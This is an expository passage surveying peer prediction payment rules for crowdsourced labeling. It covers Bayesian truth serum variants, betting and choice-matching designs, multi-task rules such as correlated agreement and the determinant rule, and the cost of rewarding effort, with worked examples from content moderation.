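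The main limit on both rules is that people must make a forecast before they see what they will report on. A website can easily ask for one before it shows an image, and a shop can ask before it delivers a camera, but a pollster can't because people already hold their opinions when the poll begins. Witkowski and Parkes suggest a scale from 0 to 10 for workers who find probabilities awkward.

### More than two answers

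When there are two possible answers, a worker who sees a problem can only raise their estimate that a peer will answer "problem" and lower their estimate for "fine". With three or more answers, a signal can raise the probability of several of them, so the direction of the change no longer identifies the signal. Forecasting is also harder because workers have to give a share for every answer.

In *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Non-Binary Signals*, Radanovic and Faltings (2013) study rules that ask workers for both an answer and a forecast of others' answers and pay for each separately, so that neither affects the payment for the other. They prove that no such rule makes honesty an equilibrium for every set of beliefs, but that one can if signals are self-predicting.

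Under their rule, a worker whose answer matches a peer's earns 1 divided by the share that peer forecast for the answer. A peer who saw "problem" forecasts 40% for "problem", so a match on it pays 1/0.40 = 2.5, while a peer who saw "fine" forecasts 85% for "fine", so a match on that pays 1/0.85 = 1.18. A worker who saw "problem" expects to earn 0.40 × 2.5 = 1 by saying so and 0.60 × 1.18 = 0.71 by saying "fine". An honest answer earns exactly 1 on average because the worker's estimate of the chance of a match equals the forecast of any peer who matches. A lie earns less than 1 on average if people who saw the other signal think a peer is more likely to have seen it than the liar does. Signals with this property are called self-predicting. A proper scoring rule pays separately for the worker's own forecast.

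The rule resembles the 1/prior rule, but uses a peer's forecast in place of the known frequency. Like that rule, it can pay more for a vague answer than for a truthful one. In the website example where workers can also say "suspicious", those who saw "problem" expect 40% of peers to say "suspicious", while those who saw "suspicious" expect 32.5%. Workers who saw "problem" therefore earn 0.40/0.325 = 1.23 on average by saying "suspicious", which is more than they would earn by answering truthfully.

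Radanovic and Faltings (2014), in *Incentives for Truthful Information Elicitation of Continuous Signals*, point out that payments can also become very large, because dividing by a forecast of 1% multiplies the reward for a match by 100. They propose testing for consistency instead, since honest workers who give the same answer should make similar forecasts. The requester pays for the forecast with a proper scoring rule, and deducts 1 if a worker's answer matches a peer's but their forecasts differ by more than a threshold.

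An honest worker who shares the peer's prior never pays this penalty. A worker who saw "problem" but says "fine" matches 60% of peers. Those peers forecast 15% while the worker forecasts 40%, so the lie costs 0.60 on average. Changing the forecast to fit the lie would avoid the penalty but lower the payment for the forecast. The rule works for vague answers like "suspicious", and payments stay within fixed limits. But the penalty for some lies is small. A worker who saw "fine" but says "problem" matches only 15% of peers, so that lie costs 0.15 on average.

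The threshold also allows workers' priors to differ somewhat. If one worker thinks that 25% of items break the rules, their forecasts will be 43% and 16% instead of 40% and 15%. A threshold larger than these differences but smaller than the 25-point gap between the two signals would not penalize honest workers. A requester who doesn't know what threshold to set can use a third worker who gave a different answer, and apply the penalty only if the first worker's forecast is closer to the third worker's than to that of the peer who gave the same answer. For measurements such as air quality, Radanovic and Faltings count two readings as a match if they lie within an interval of random width. They later show, however, that no rule can make honesty strictly best for every mixed group of workers with different private beliefs.

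### Bets in place of forecasts

Workers can reveal what they expect others to say by betting on it. In a *Bayesian market*, which Aurélien Baillon proposed in 2017, the requester offers an asset whose final value is the share of people who answer "yes". As Lehmann describes it, a worker who answers "yes" buys the asset at a price the requester sets, and a worker who answers "no" sells it.

Suppose the question is whether an image breaks the rules, and the price is 0.25. Workers who saw a problem expect 40% of their peers to say "yes", so they buy and expect to gain 0.15. Workers who saw nothing wrong expect 15%, so they sell and expect to gain 0.10. The two groups make different choices at any price between 0.15 and 0.40. At any other price, everyone buys or everyone sells. The Peer Truth Serum has the same safe range for its published share of "problem", because under both rules a worker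 compares an expectation about peers with a public number. Lehmann notes that the requester can guess a sensible price or draw one at random.

Baillon, Peker and van der Zee (2025), in *Peer betting to elicit unverifiable information*, set the price at the share of "yes" answers that everyone expects before looking, which is 0.20 in the example. A worker who answers "yes" earns a fixed stake multiplied by the actual share minus the expected share. A worker who answers "no" earns the same stake multiplied by the expected share minus the actual share. If everyone gives the same answer, the requester cancels the bets.

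With honest peers, a worker who saw a problem expects to gain 0.20 of the stake by saying so and to lose 0.20 by denying it. A worker who saw no problem expects to gain 0.05 by saying so and to lose 0.05 by reporting one. A worker who looks at the image and answers honestly therefore expects to gain 0.2 × 0.20 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.08 of the stake, while one who guesses expects to gain nothing. Baillon and colleagues prove that if every worker would be willing to look for less than this, there is an equilibrium in which everyone looks and answers honestly, and it pays more than any equilibrium in which nobody looks. Their proof assumes an unlimited number of workers, so that a single answer doesn't change the share.

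Workers need to agree only on the expected share of each answer, not on a whole prior. Baillon and colleagues call even this a strong assumption, but list cases where it is plausible. People may have no reason to expect one answer more than the other, or the requester may publish last month's figure or its own estimate. Publishing either figure requires the requester to have data, as the 1/prior rule does.

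Cancelling the bets protects the requester only if all workers give the same answer. Suppose nine workers in ten always say "yes" and the rest are honest. Then "yes" answers make up 0.92 of the total, and everyone who says "yes" earns 0.72 of the stake, nine times what an honest crowd earns. An honest worker who says "no" loses 0.72 of the stake.

### A side question that the requester can check

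*Choice matching*, which Cvitanić, Prelec and colleagues proposed in 2019, adds a side question with a checkable answer to the main question, which nobody can check. Workers are paid for their side answers under a proper scoring rule, and also get a share of the average score of everyone who gave the same answer to the main question. They therefore want to be in the group whose members will do best on the side question.

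Lehmann illustrates this with a forecast of how much of the world's energy will come from fusion in 2100. The side question is whether a company will reach a certain fusion milestone by 2030. Sceptics about 2100 will probably be sceptical about 2030 too. A sceptic who claims to be an optimist about 2100 joins a group whose answers about 2030 she thinks are wrong, so she expects to earn less.

The forecast of other workers' answers can also serve as the side question. Members of the group that says "problem" forecast 0.40, and members of the group that says "fine" forecast 0.15. Someone who saw "problem" expects the first group's forecasts to score 0.76 on average and the second group's to score 0.70. The quadratic version of peer prediction gives the same payments, but here the requester gets the forecasts from the workers instead of calculating them from a known prior.

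Choosing the side question is difficult. If people with different views on the main question would answer the side question the same way, the groups score equally well and workers lose nothing by lying. If workers disagree about how the two questions are related, some may expect to score higher in the wrong group.

The table lists what each rule requires. Under every rule, honesty is the best choice only for workers who expect their peers to be honest.

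| Rule | What a worker does | Workers needed | What workers must believe about one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian truth serum | Answers and forecasts | A large crowd, with the minimum depending on the prior | They share a prior and err independently |
| Shadow forecast | Answers one of two options and forecasts | 3 | They share a prior and err independently |
| Before and after | Forecasts, looks, then forecasts again or answers | 2 | Seeing a problem makes a peer's "problem" more likely; priors can differ |
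| Match divided by a peer's forecast | Answers and forecasts every option | 2 | They share a prior, and signals are self-predicting |
| Consistency penalty | Answers and forecasts every option | 2, or 3 without a threshold | Peers with the same signal make more similar forecasts than peers with different signals |
| Bayesian market | Buys or sells | A large crowd | They share a prior |
| Peer betting | Bets "yes" or "no" | A large crowd | They expect the same share of "yes" before looking |
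| Choice matching | Answers the main question and a side question | Enough for several to give each answer | People who share their answer also share their view on the side question |

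## Comparing two workers over several tasks

Asking workers for forecasts tells the requester how common each answer should be, but it adds work to every item. If each worker labels several items, the requester can instead check how often two workers give the same answer to *different* items. Two honest workers give matching answers more often for the same image than for two unrelated images, while two workers who always click "fine" match equally often in both cases. Researchers call rules that use this comparison *multi-task rules*. These rules need only two workers, who submit only their answers.

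These payment rules assume that, before anyone looks at the items, each is equally likely to break the content rules, and that what workers see on one item does not depend on what they see on another. If a batch mixes holiday photographs with weapons adverts, agreement across different items no longer shows how much agreement comes from chance. *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Tasks* (2016) gives an example with three dissimilar items in which honest workers lose money on average under a simple extension of one of these payment rules.

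### Subtracting agreement across different items

Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed the first such rule, for questions with two answers, in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (2013). Suppose Ann and Bob both label item 1, Ann also labels item 2, and Bob also labels item 3. Each earns 1 if their answers to item 1 match, and loses 1 if Ann's answer to item 2 matches Bob's to item 3.

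In the moderation example, honest workers agree about the same item 76% of the time. On different items, both say "problem" with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 and both say "fine" with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so they agree 68% of the time. Honest workers therefore earn 0.76 − 0.68 = 0.08 on average. If both always say "fine", they agree every time on the same item and on different items, so they earn 1 − 1 = 0.

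The table compares the rule with output agreement.

| What workers do | Output agreement | Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule |
|---|---|---|
| All are honest | 0.76 | 0.08 |
| All report only half of the problems they see | 0.84 | 0.02 |
| All say "fine" | 1.00 | 0 |
| All guess, saying "problem" one time in five | 0.68 | 0 |
| One always says "fine", the rest are honest | 0.80 | 0 |

Under output agreement, honest workers earn less than those who always say "fine". Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, workers who ignore the images earn nothing, whatever the others do. On the website where half of the items break the rules, looking at an image adds 0.125 to a worker's pay under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, compared with only 0.02 under output agreement.

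Ann must not know which item she shares with Bob. If she did, she could say "fine" about that item and "problem" about the other without looking at either, and earn 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60 on average against an honest Bob. If she doesn't know, each of her reports is equally likely to be compared with Bob's report on the same item or with his report on a different one. A report of "problem" then earns the probability that Bob says "problem" about the same item, minus the probability that he says it about a different one.

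| Ann saw | Says "problem" | Says "fine" |
|---|---|---|
| "problem" | 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20 | 0.60 − 0.80 = −0.20 |
| "fine" | 0.15 − 0.20 = −0.05 | 0.85 − 0.80 = 0.05 |

Peer betting gives these same gains and losses for a stake of 1. It needs everyone to expect the same share of "yes" answers before looking at the item, whereas here the share comes from Bob's answers to other items.

Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that workers cannot earn more on average than they do when everyone is honest. Any way of turning a signal into a report is a mixture of four simple strategies: telling the truth, reversing it, always saying "problem" and always saying "fine". A worker's average pay is the corresponding weighted average of what these strategies earn. Always giving the same answer earns 0. Two workers who both tell the truth, or both reverse it, each earn 0.08, while a truth-teller paired with a reverser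 earns −0.08. Therefore, no mixture can average more than 0.08.

Let *d* be the probability that a worker says "problem" after seeing a problem, minus the probability of saying it after seeing nothing wrong. It is 1 for an honest worker, 0.5 for one who reports half of the problems, 0 for one who ignores the item and −1 for one who reverses the labels. In every case, average pay is 0.08 × *d*₁ × *d*₂, where *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the two workers' values. If everyone ignores the items, a worker who starts looking still earns nothing, so the uninformative equilibrium remains, but workers now earn less in it than when everyone is honest.

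Dasgupta and Ghosh also show how to weaken that equilibrium. If each item has any chance of being labeled by a trustworthy worker, careful and honest work by everyone is essentially the only equilibrium, even when the requester can't tell who the trustworthy workers are. The smaller that chance, the more the requester has to scale up the payments to make careful work worthwhile.

Workers may differ in accuracy, and the requester doesn't need to know how accurate each one is, as long as they are all right more than half the time when they try. Each item must be used equally often for comparison, and no item may have less accurate peers than the others. Otherwise, workers could save their effort for the items that affect their pay more.

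The payment rule pays little when one answer is rare. If only 1% of items broke the rules, equally accurate honest workers would earn about 0.005 per item instead of 0.08. Dasgupta and Ghosh note that the requester therefore needs some limit on how lopsided the answers can be to choose payments that cover workers' effort.

The requester can also use every pair of answers instead of picking three items. *Securely Trading Unverifiable Information without Trust* (Kong, Ma and Wu, 2019) gives a formula that takes the share of items on which two workers agree and subtracts the share of matches when one worker's answer is paired with the other's answer to a different item. Suppose Ann labels five images "problem", "fine", "fine", "problem", "fine", and Bob says "problem" about the first and "fine" about the rest. They agree on four of the five images, or 0.8. There are 20 ways to pair one of Ann's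 answers with Bob's answer to a different image, and 10 of these pairs match, or 0.5. Each worker therefore scores 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3.

### When neighbouring answers go together

With more than two possible answers, paying only for exact matches can fail to encourage truthful answers. In the earlier example where workers can also say "suspicious", a worker who sees "suspicious" becomes more confident that a peer saw "problem", because violations produce both signals.

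*Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) describes such relationships with a *delta matrix*. Each entry is the probability that two workers see a particular pair of signals on the same item, minus the probability that they see that pair on different items. A positive entry means that the two signals are positively correlated. For "problem" and "suspicious", the entry is 0.048 − 0.12 × 0.32 = 0.0096.

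| | Peer sees "problem" | Peer sees "suspicious" | Peer sees "fine" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Worker sees "problem"** | 0.0576 | 0.0096 | −0.0672 |
| **Worker sees "suspicious"** | 0.0096 | 0.0016 | −0.0112 |
| **Worker sees "fine"** | −0.0672 | −0.0112 | 0.0784 |

If the requester applies Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule to three answers, honest workers earn the sum of the diagonal, 0.1376. If both workers say "problem" whenever they see "suspicious", they also collect the two entries of 0.0096 and earn 0.1568. Honesty is not an equilibrium, because a worker who does this alone against an honest peer also gains, earning the entry of 0.0096 instead of the one of 0.0016.

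Shnayder and colleagues fix this with the *correlated agreement* rule. It works like Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, but it counts two reports as agreeing whenever their entry in the delta matrix is positive. "Problem" now counts as agreeing with "suspicious" as well as with itself. Honest workers earn 0.1568, the sum of all the positive entries, and can no longer gain by merging the two answers.

Whatever two workers do, their average pay is the sum of some entries of the delta matrix. When both are honest, the sum includes every positive entry and no negative one, so no other plan can pay more. If one worker's answer doesn't depend on the item, the sum includes either all of a column or none of it. Each column adds up to 0, so that worker earns nothing on average.

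A rule is *informed truthful* if honesty by everyone pays at least as much as any other joint behaviour, and strictly more than any in which someone ignores their signal. Correlated agreement has this property for every kind of signal, provided that the requester knows which entries are positive, whatever their size. Workers can therefore differ somewhat, as long as the same signals are positively correlated for every pair of workers. Zhang and colleagues point out that this guarantee, like most of the others, concerns only average pay.

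The drawback is that the rule may not reward every distinction. In the table, the rows for "problem" and "suspicious" have the same signs, so a worker who sees a problem earns just as much by calling it suspicious. According to *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021), honesty is strictly best if no two rows and no two columns have the same signs. A scale with more steps can meet this condition. Shnayder and colleagues describe essays graded from one to five, where each grade is positively correlated with itself and its neighbours. A one then counts as agreeing with a one or a two, while a two counts as agreeing with a one, a two or a three. No two rows have the same signs, so workers earn less if they merge grades.

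Shnayder and colleagues prove that if any rule using only the signs of the delta matrix makes honesty strictly better than every other strategy except a shared relabelling, correlated agreement does too. For some signals, no rule that scores pairs of reports and subtracts a comparison score can achieve this, even if the requester knows the whole delta matrix.

Shnayder and colleagues measured how common these patterns are in 325,523 grades that students in 17 online courses gave one another on 104 questions. Exact matching is safe when each signal makes every other signal less likely. That was true of about a third of the questions with three possible grades and of none with four or five. In about half of the 104 questions, no two grades had the same signs. The students may not have graded honestly, but the analysis assumes that their grades were close enough to honest.

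A requester who doesn't know the signs can estimate them from the reports. Shnayder and colleagues divide the items at random into two halves and use the signs from each half to score the other. Workers can change the estimated signs by lying, but they gain nothing, because honest reports scored with the correct signs pay the most. The guarantee is approximate, and the number of items it needs grows with the cube of the number of possible answers.

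### Paying for shared information

Correlated agreement fixes in advance which reports count as agreeing. If all of a worker's peers swap the labels, an honest worker earns −0.08 and would do better by swapping too. Honest reporting is therefore a good response to honest peers, but not to every strategy peers might use.

*An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) proposed paying workers for the amount of information that their reports share with a peer's reports, whatever form the relationship takes. The measure of shared information must be 0 when the two workers' reports are unrelated, and it must never increase when one worker's reports are *garbled*, meaning changed according to some fixed or random rule. Information theorists call the second condition the *data processing inequality*.

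Any reporting strategy is a garbling of what the worker saw (the signal). A worker who always says "fine" discards the whole signal, and one who reports half of the problems discards part of it. No strategy can make the report contain more information about a peer's answers than the signal did, so a worker paid by such a measure does best by telling the truth, whatever the peers do. Researchers call such a rule *dominantly truthful* if honesty also pays strictly more than garbling when a peer is honest. Relabelling the answers is an exception, because it discards nothing and always pays the same as honesty. Under Kong and Schoenebeck's approach, a worker who garbles also lowers the pay of honest peers.

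The best-known measure is Claude Shannon's *mutual information*, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between how often each pair of answers occurs and how often it would occur by chance. In the moderation example it is 0.028, but it falls to 0.012 if one worker reports only half of the problems. Another measure adds up the absolute values of the entries in the delta matrix. Honest workers score 0.16 on it, twice what Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule pays them.

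Kong and Schoenebeck show that several older rules also pay for shared information. In peer prediction with the logarithmic rule, the forecasts implied by an honest worker's answers score on average 0.028 more than a forecast based only on the prior. This difference equals Shannon's measure of shared information.

These measures depend on probabilities, which the requester has to estimate from a limited number of answers. In any finite batch, two people who guess will agree slightly more or less often than expected. A measure that can't fall below 0 counts a deviation in either direction as information, so guessers earn money. Kong and Schoenebeck's guarantee therefore holds exactly only when workers label an unlimited number of items.

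### The determinant rule

Kong found a measure that a requester can estimate from a small batch without this error. When there are two possible answers, it uses the *determinant* of the table of joint probabilities, which is the probability that both workers say "problem" times the probability that both say "fine", minus the product of the two mixed probabilities. In the moderation example, this is 0.08 × 0.68 − 0.12 × 0.12 = 0.04. The determinant is 0 when the workers' answers are unrelated and negative when they tend to disagree. Average pay is proportional to the square of the determinant, which is 0.0016 in this example.

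To calculate the payment, the requester:

1. gives both workers the same items and divides these into two groups;
2. counts, for each group, how often each pair of answers occurs;
3. works out the determinant of each table of counts;
4. multiplies the two determinants.

In Kong's illustration with 11 questions, the determinants are −6 and −4, so each worker earns their product, 24. The workers tend to give opposite answers, but they earn money because they do so consistently.

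The requester needs two separate groups of tasks because squaring the determinant of a single group would pay guessers whenever chance moved it away from 0 in either direction. With two groups, a guesser's two determinants are as likely to have opposite signs as the same sign, so gains and losses cancel on average.

Each worker's garbling multiplies the determinant by that worker's *d*, the difference defined above, so average pay is proportional to 0.0016 × *d*₁² × *d*₂². Because of the squares, a worker earns the most on average when *d* is 1 or −1, whatever the peer does. The table compares this rule with Dasgupta and Ghosh's, giving average pay as a share of what two honest workers earn.

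| Behaviour | Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule | Determinant rule |
|---|---|---|
| One reports half of the problems, the peer is honest | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| One always says "fine", the peer is honest | 0 | 0 |
| Both swap the labels | 1 | 1 |
| One is honest, the peer swaps the labels | −1 | 1 |

The same argument works for any number of possible answers, because garbling never increases the absolute value of a determinant, and only relabelling leaves it unchanged. The rule is dominantly truthful and informed truthful. The requester doesn't need to know what workers believe, and workers can differ in their beliefs and abilities.

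Kong shows that the payments can also be used to rank workers. When two workers are both scored against a third whose answers carry information, the difference between their average payments is proportional to the difference in the quality of their answers. Quality here is measured against the true answers, even though nobody has seen them. In the moderation example, a worker who notices 35% of violations instead of 60%, with the same 10% false-alarm rate, earns a quarter as much as the others.

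The rule needs at least 2*n* items for questions with *n* possible answers. A table of counts has a determinant of 0 unless both workers have given every answer at least once, so each of the two groups must contain at least *n* items. Yes-or-no questions need at least four items, and five-star ratings need at least ten.

With the minimum of four moderation items, each group contributes 1, −1 or 0, and it contributes 0 if either worker gives both items the same answer. Honest workers get a nonzero payment on fewer than 2% of batches, and about a third of those payments are negative. Their average payment is 0.0064 per batch. A requester can scale the payments up, but this also increases their variation, which affects what the rule costs.

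The determinant rule can pay nothing on average even when workers' answers are closely related, as in the example with "problem", "suspicious" and "fine". Because there are only two kinds of item, what a worker who sees "suspicious" expects of a peer is a blend of one quarter what someone who saw "problem" expects and three quarters what someone who saw "fine" expects. The determinant is 0 whenever one row of the table is a blend of the others, so honest workers, liars and guessers all average exactly 0, while correlated agreement pays honest workers 0.1568. In general, if workers err independently, the determinant rule can pay honest workers more than 0 on average only if there are at least as many kinds of item as answers.

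### How few items can be enough

Three papers from 2026 settle much of what rules like Kong's can and can't do. The chance that two workers give a particular sequence of answers on *k* items is a product of *k* probabilities, so average pay under any rule that uses *k* items is a sum of terms that each multiply at most *k* probabilities. Shannon's measure contains logarithms and can't be written this way, so no fixed number of items is enough to produce an estimate of it whose average is exactly right.

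Aznag, Bowers and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction*, ask which measures remain possible. When a question has two possible answers, average pay must be 0 whenever the determinant is 0, since the workers' answers are then unrelated. The formula for average pay must therefore contain the determinant as a factor. The determinant can be negative, but average pay must not be, because workers can always get 0 by guessing, so the formula must contain the determinant squared. Each term of the determinant multiplies two probabilities, so each term of its square multiplies four, and no rule can work with fewer than four items. Aznag and colleagues prove this for questions with any number of answers.

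With four or five items and two possible answers, Kong's rule is the only one, apart from rescaling. With six items, other rules exist. Aznag and colleagues give one that multiplies the squared determinant by a factor that increases as one answer becomes more common than the other. The factor is 1 when both answers are equally common and 1.72 in the moderation example.

Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule needs only two or three items, but it relies on the requester knowing that workers tend to agree, and under it honesty is the best reply only to peers who don't reverse their answers. It therefore doesn't contradict the result of Aznag and colleagues, who consider rules that must work however the two workers' signals are related.

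Aznag and colleagues also improve Kong's calculation. Suppose two honest workers agree on all four items, and two of these are problems. Under Kong's version, each worker earns nothing if the requester happens to put both problems in the same group, and 1 otherwise. The new version in effect averages over every way of dividing the items, so each worker always earns 2/3. Average pay stays the same, and no other calculation with that average and the same number of items makes payments vary less.

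If the number of items can vary, a different rule based on the quadratic score needs fewer than three items on average, though a particular batch may need many more. It also pays for any relationship between the two workers' answers, even if the determinant is 0.

For questions with more answers, Kong (2026), in *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality*, proves that 2*n* items are necessary as well as sufficient. A requester who wants this guarantee for five-star ratings needs to give each pair of workers at least ten items in common.

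The guarantee also fails when two workers choose from answer sets of different sizes. Suppose Alice rates films from one to five stars and Bob gives a thumbs up or down. Kong proves that if guessing earns nothing and garbling never raises pay, Alice's average pay must be 0 under every rule with a fixed number of items. The proof first shows that her average pay must be 0 whenever she leaves at least one of her five answers unused. Any relationship between five-star and two-way ratings can be produced by garbling one in which Alice uses only two of her answers. Her average pay in that case is 0, and garbling can't raise it. Bob has fewer answers than Alice, so the requester can still reward him.

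A requester who guards against fewer kinds of lying can use fewer items. Kong describes a four-item rule, for any number of answers, whose average pay is the sum of the squared entries of the delta matrix. It protects against workers who swap labels, ignore the item or mix the two, but not against workers who merge similar answers. In the example with three answers, an honest worker with an honest peer averages 0.019, and one who says "problem" for everything suspicious averages 0.022.

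### Workers who see the whole batch first

Kong's guarantee for the determinant rule assumes that a worker treats every item the same way. But a worker who can see the whole batch before answering may let some answers depend on others. For example, a student grading four essays may be reluctant to fail all of them.

Frongillo (2026) proves in *Joint-task truthfulness of the DMI mechanism* that even for such a worker, honesty is a best reply to peers who treat every item alike. With four items, the worker's average pay is 0 if the two signals in either group are the same, whatever the worker reports. If the signals differ within both groups, the worker can report each pair correctly or the wrong way round. Average pay is highest when the worker makes the same choice in both groups, as an honest worker does. In the moderation example, an honest worker then earns 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625 on average,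 where 0.25 is the gap between what the two signals imply about a peer.

This guarantee is weak for small batches. A moderation worker sees different signals within both groups only about one time in ten. Otherwise, a worker who knows the groups and has looked at everything earns no more by being honest than by lying.

If peers also coordinate across items, the guarantee fails. Suppose both workers ignore four images and answer "problem", "fine", "problem", "fine". Both determinants are 1, so each worker earns 1 for certain. Honest workers earn 0.25 on average in Frongillo's example, where they always agree and the two answers are equally common. Kong's design gives each worker the items in an independent random order, which breaks up patterns based on position.

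The determinant rule also depends on workers having only as many signals as there are answers. Frongillo cites joint work showing that the rule is generally not truthful when workers have finer impressions than they can report, as when images range from harmless to appalling. The proof for four items assumes that any two images a worker would call "fine" lead to identical beliefs about the peer. If one of them is nearly a "problem" and the other is plainly harmless, the beliefs differ, and the worker can gain by reporting the borderline image as a problem.

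## Effort, risk and what the payments cost

In the moderation example, Jurca and Faltings's cheapest one-peer payments make honesty worth 1 cent more than lying, but pay very little extra for looking. A worker who clicks "fine" without looking earns 1.76 cents per item on average, and one who looks and answers honestly earns 1.96. If looking takes more than 0.2 cents' worth of time, a worker who cares only about money won't look.

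### Covering the cost of looking

Suppose looking at one item costs a worker *c*, in money. If peers look and answer honestly, the requester has to scale up the payments until an honest worker earns at least *c* more per item than anyone can earn without looking.

Under output agreement, no payment makes looking worthwhile on the website where 20% of items break the rules, because always saying "fine" pays better. On the website where half of the items break the rules, with a payment of 1 for a match, looking raises a worker's expected payment by only 0.02, so a match has to pay 50*c* to cover the cost of looking, *c*. If looking costs 1 cent, each match pays 50 cents, and honest workers, who match 67% of the time, average 33.5 cents for work that costs them 1 cent.

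Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, looking raises a worker's average score by 0.08 on the first website and 0.125 on the second, so the requester has to multiply the scores by 12.5*c* or 8*c*. Because not looking earns 0 on average, honest workers then average *c*. But a single score can be −1, and on the first website that worker would owe 12.5*c*. If the requester adds 12.5*c* to every payment there so that nobody can lose money, the average rises to 13.5*c*.

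| Rule | Items that break the rules | Gain from looking | Payment per point | Average pay if nobody can lose money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output agreement | 20% | −0.04 | none is enough | – |
| Output agreement | 50% | 0.02 | 50*c* | 33.5*c* |
| Dasgupta and Ghosh | 20% | 0.08 | 12.5*c* | 13.5*c* |
| Dasgupta and Ghosh | 50% | 0.125 | 8*c* | 9*c* |

Every rule here also needs a second label to compare with the first. *Optimal Contracting with Costly State Verification, with an Application to Crowdsourcing* (Bohren and Kravitz, 2016) derives the best contract for a firm that monitors workers by comparing their messages and can't pay them less than zero. The firm should compare messages with an arbitrarily small probability if it can commit to truthfully revealing other workers' messages, but it has to compare more often if it can hide them.

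The gain from effort shrinks when honest workers often disagree. Shnayder and Parkes (2016), in *Practical Peer Prediction for Peer Assessment*, simulated several rules on three million peer assessments by students on the online course platform edX. Under every rule, the gain from effort was fairly low because the students frequently disagreed. Shnayder and Parkes also measured how much scores varied, since erratic scores are unfair, put off people who dislike risk, and make it harder to learn which behaviour is rewarded. Scores varied least under correlated agreement. Because they applied the rules to existing assessments, they could measure the strength and noise of the incentives but not how students would respond to them.

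### Setting the reward when costs are unknown

So far, *c* has been a known number that is the same for everyone. Liu and Chen (2016), in *Learning to Incentivize*, let it vary from worker to worker and from task to task. In their model of output agreement, a worker answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability *p*ₕ if they make an effort and *p*ₗ if they don't. The requester pays a bonus *B* for matching a peer. If a peer is right with probability *p* on average, effort raises a worker's expected bonus by

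*B* × (*p*ₕ − *p*ₗ) × (2*p* − 1)

A worker makes the effort if it costs less than this. The average accuracy *p* depends on how many workers make the effort, so the requester has to solve for both together.

Suppose effort raises accuracy from 60% to 80%, and its cost is spread evenly between 0 and 10 cents.

| Bonus for a match | Share who make the effort | Average accuracy | Average bonus paid per answer |
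|---|---|---|---|
| 25 cents | 12.5% | 62.5% | 13 cents |
| 50 cents | 33% | 67% | 28 cents |
| 83 cents | 100% | 80% | 57 cents |

Raising the bonus from 50 to 83 cents triples the share of workers who make the effort, because each careful worker makes it more profitable for the others to be careful. Even so, the requester pays 57 cents for effort that costs workers 5 cents on average. Liu and Chen show that comparing each worker's answer with the majority answer of the others, instead of with one peer's answer, gets the same effort for less money if enough people answer each question.

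A requester who doesn't know what effort costs workers can use Liu and Chen's procedure, in which workers state their cost for each task and the requester draws a random cutoff. Workers who state a cost below the cutoff can earn the bonus by matching a peer. The others get the bonus with a probability that doesn't depend on their answer. Workers who overstate their cost risk losing the chance to earn more by working, and those who understate it risk working at a loss. The requester sets each worker's bonus using only what the others have said, so workers have little to gain from inflating their costs.

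Liu and Chen measure the loss from this learning as *regret*, the total shortfall compared with a requester who knew the best bonus from the start. Regret over *T* tasks grows no faster than about *T*^(2/3) log *T*, so the average shortfall per task shrinks towards zero as *T* grows.

Asking workers about their effort costs is awkward, and output agreement pays them more for colluding than for working. *Sequential Peer Prediction* (Liu and Chen, 2017) fixes both problems by building on Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule and learning from the answers alone. If each worker is right with probability *p* on average, two workers match with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², since they can both be right or both be wrong. A requester who sees workers match 68% of the time can infer that they are right 80% of the time. By trying different bonuses and watching the match rate, the requester learns how accurate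 workers are at each bonus level. Regret, the total loss compared with always offering the best bonus, grows at about *T*^(3/4) over *T* rounds.

The inference assumes that workers are equally accurate whichever answer is correct. If everyone always said "fine", the match rate would be 100% and the formula would estimate their accuracy at 100%. Workers earn nothing by doing this under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, but the requester has to trust that they know this.

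### Noise, and payments that can't go below zero

Most of the cost in these examples comes from the requirement that no worker ever owes money. *High-Effort Crowds* (Zhang and Schoenebeck, 2023) gives an example in which a worker scores 10 on average with full effort and 9.9 with 90% effort, though bad luck can bring either score down to 0. Full effort costs the worker $10 and 90% effort costs $9, so the extra 0.1 points must be worth $1, which means paying $10 per point. The worker then earns $100 on average for $10 of effort. The requester could subtract $90 from every payment, but a worker who scored 0 would then owe $90.

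This happens with any *linear* payment, which is a fixed amount per point plus a constant. Requesters can instead pay a bonus to everyone whose score passes a threshold, or run a tournament that pays workers by rank. Both concentrate the money where extra effort makes the most difference.

How well this works depends on how clearly a worker's score reflects effort. Zhang and Schoenebeck define a rule's *sensitivity* as the rate at which a worker's expected score rises with effort, divided by the standard deviation of the score. In the moderation example, a worker who guesses, saying "problem" one time in five, matches an honest peer on 68% of items, and one who looks at every item matches on 76%. Over 100 items, the standard deviation of the honest worker's match rate is about 4.3 percentage points. Dividing the 8-point difference by this standard deviation gives output agreement a sensitivity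 of about 1.87. Using four times as many items would halve the standard deviation and double the sensitivity.

Zhang and Schoenebeck prove that if scores follow a normal distribution and the requester pays by rank, higher sensitivity never raises the smallest budget needed to get a given level of effort, and usually lowers it. The proof also assumes that a worker's effort shifts only their own score and doesn't change its spread.

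An example with two workers makes the relationship exact. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Spot Check Equivalence*, suppose that effort *e* costs a worker *e*² and that the worker with the higher score wins a prize. When both work equally hard, extra effort raises a worker's chance of winning at a rate of 0.28 times the sensitivity. The prize has to make this worth the extra cost, which rises at a rate of 2*e*. The prize must therefore be

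7.1 × *e* / sensitivity

Doubling the sensitivity halves the prize, but the prize must still cover the workers' total costs or they will not take part.

The need to cover workers' costs changes the best way to divide the money. Zhang and Schoenebeck describe ten workers, each of whom would put in $10 of effort to win a single prize of $80. Each wins $8 on average, which is $2 less than their effort costs. Raising the prize would cover their costs but also make them work harder than the requester wanted. The requester can instead share the money equally among several top workers, choosing the number so that total pay equals the total cost of the effort.

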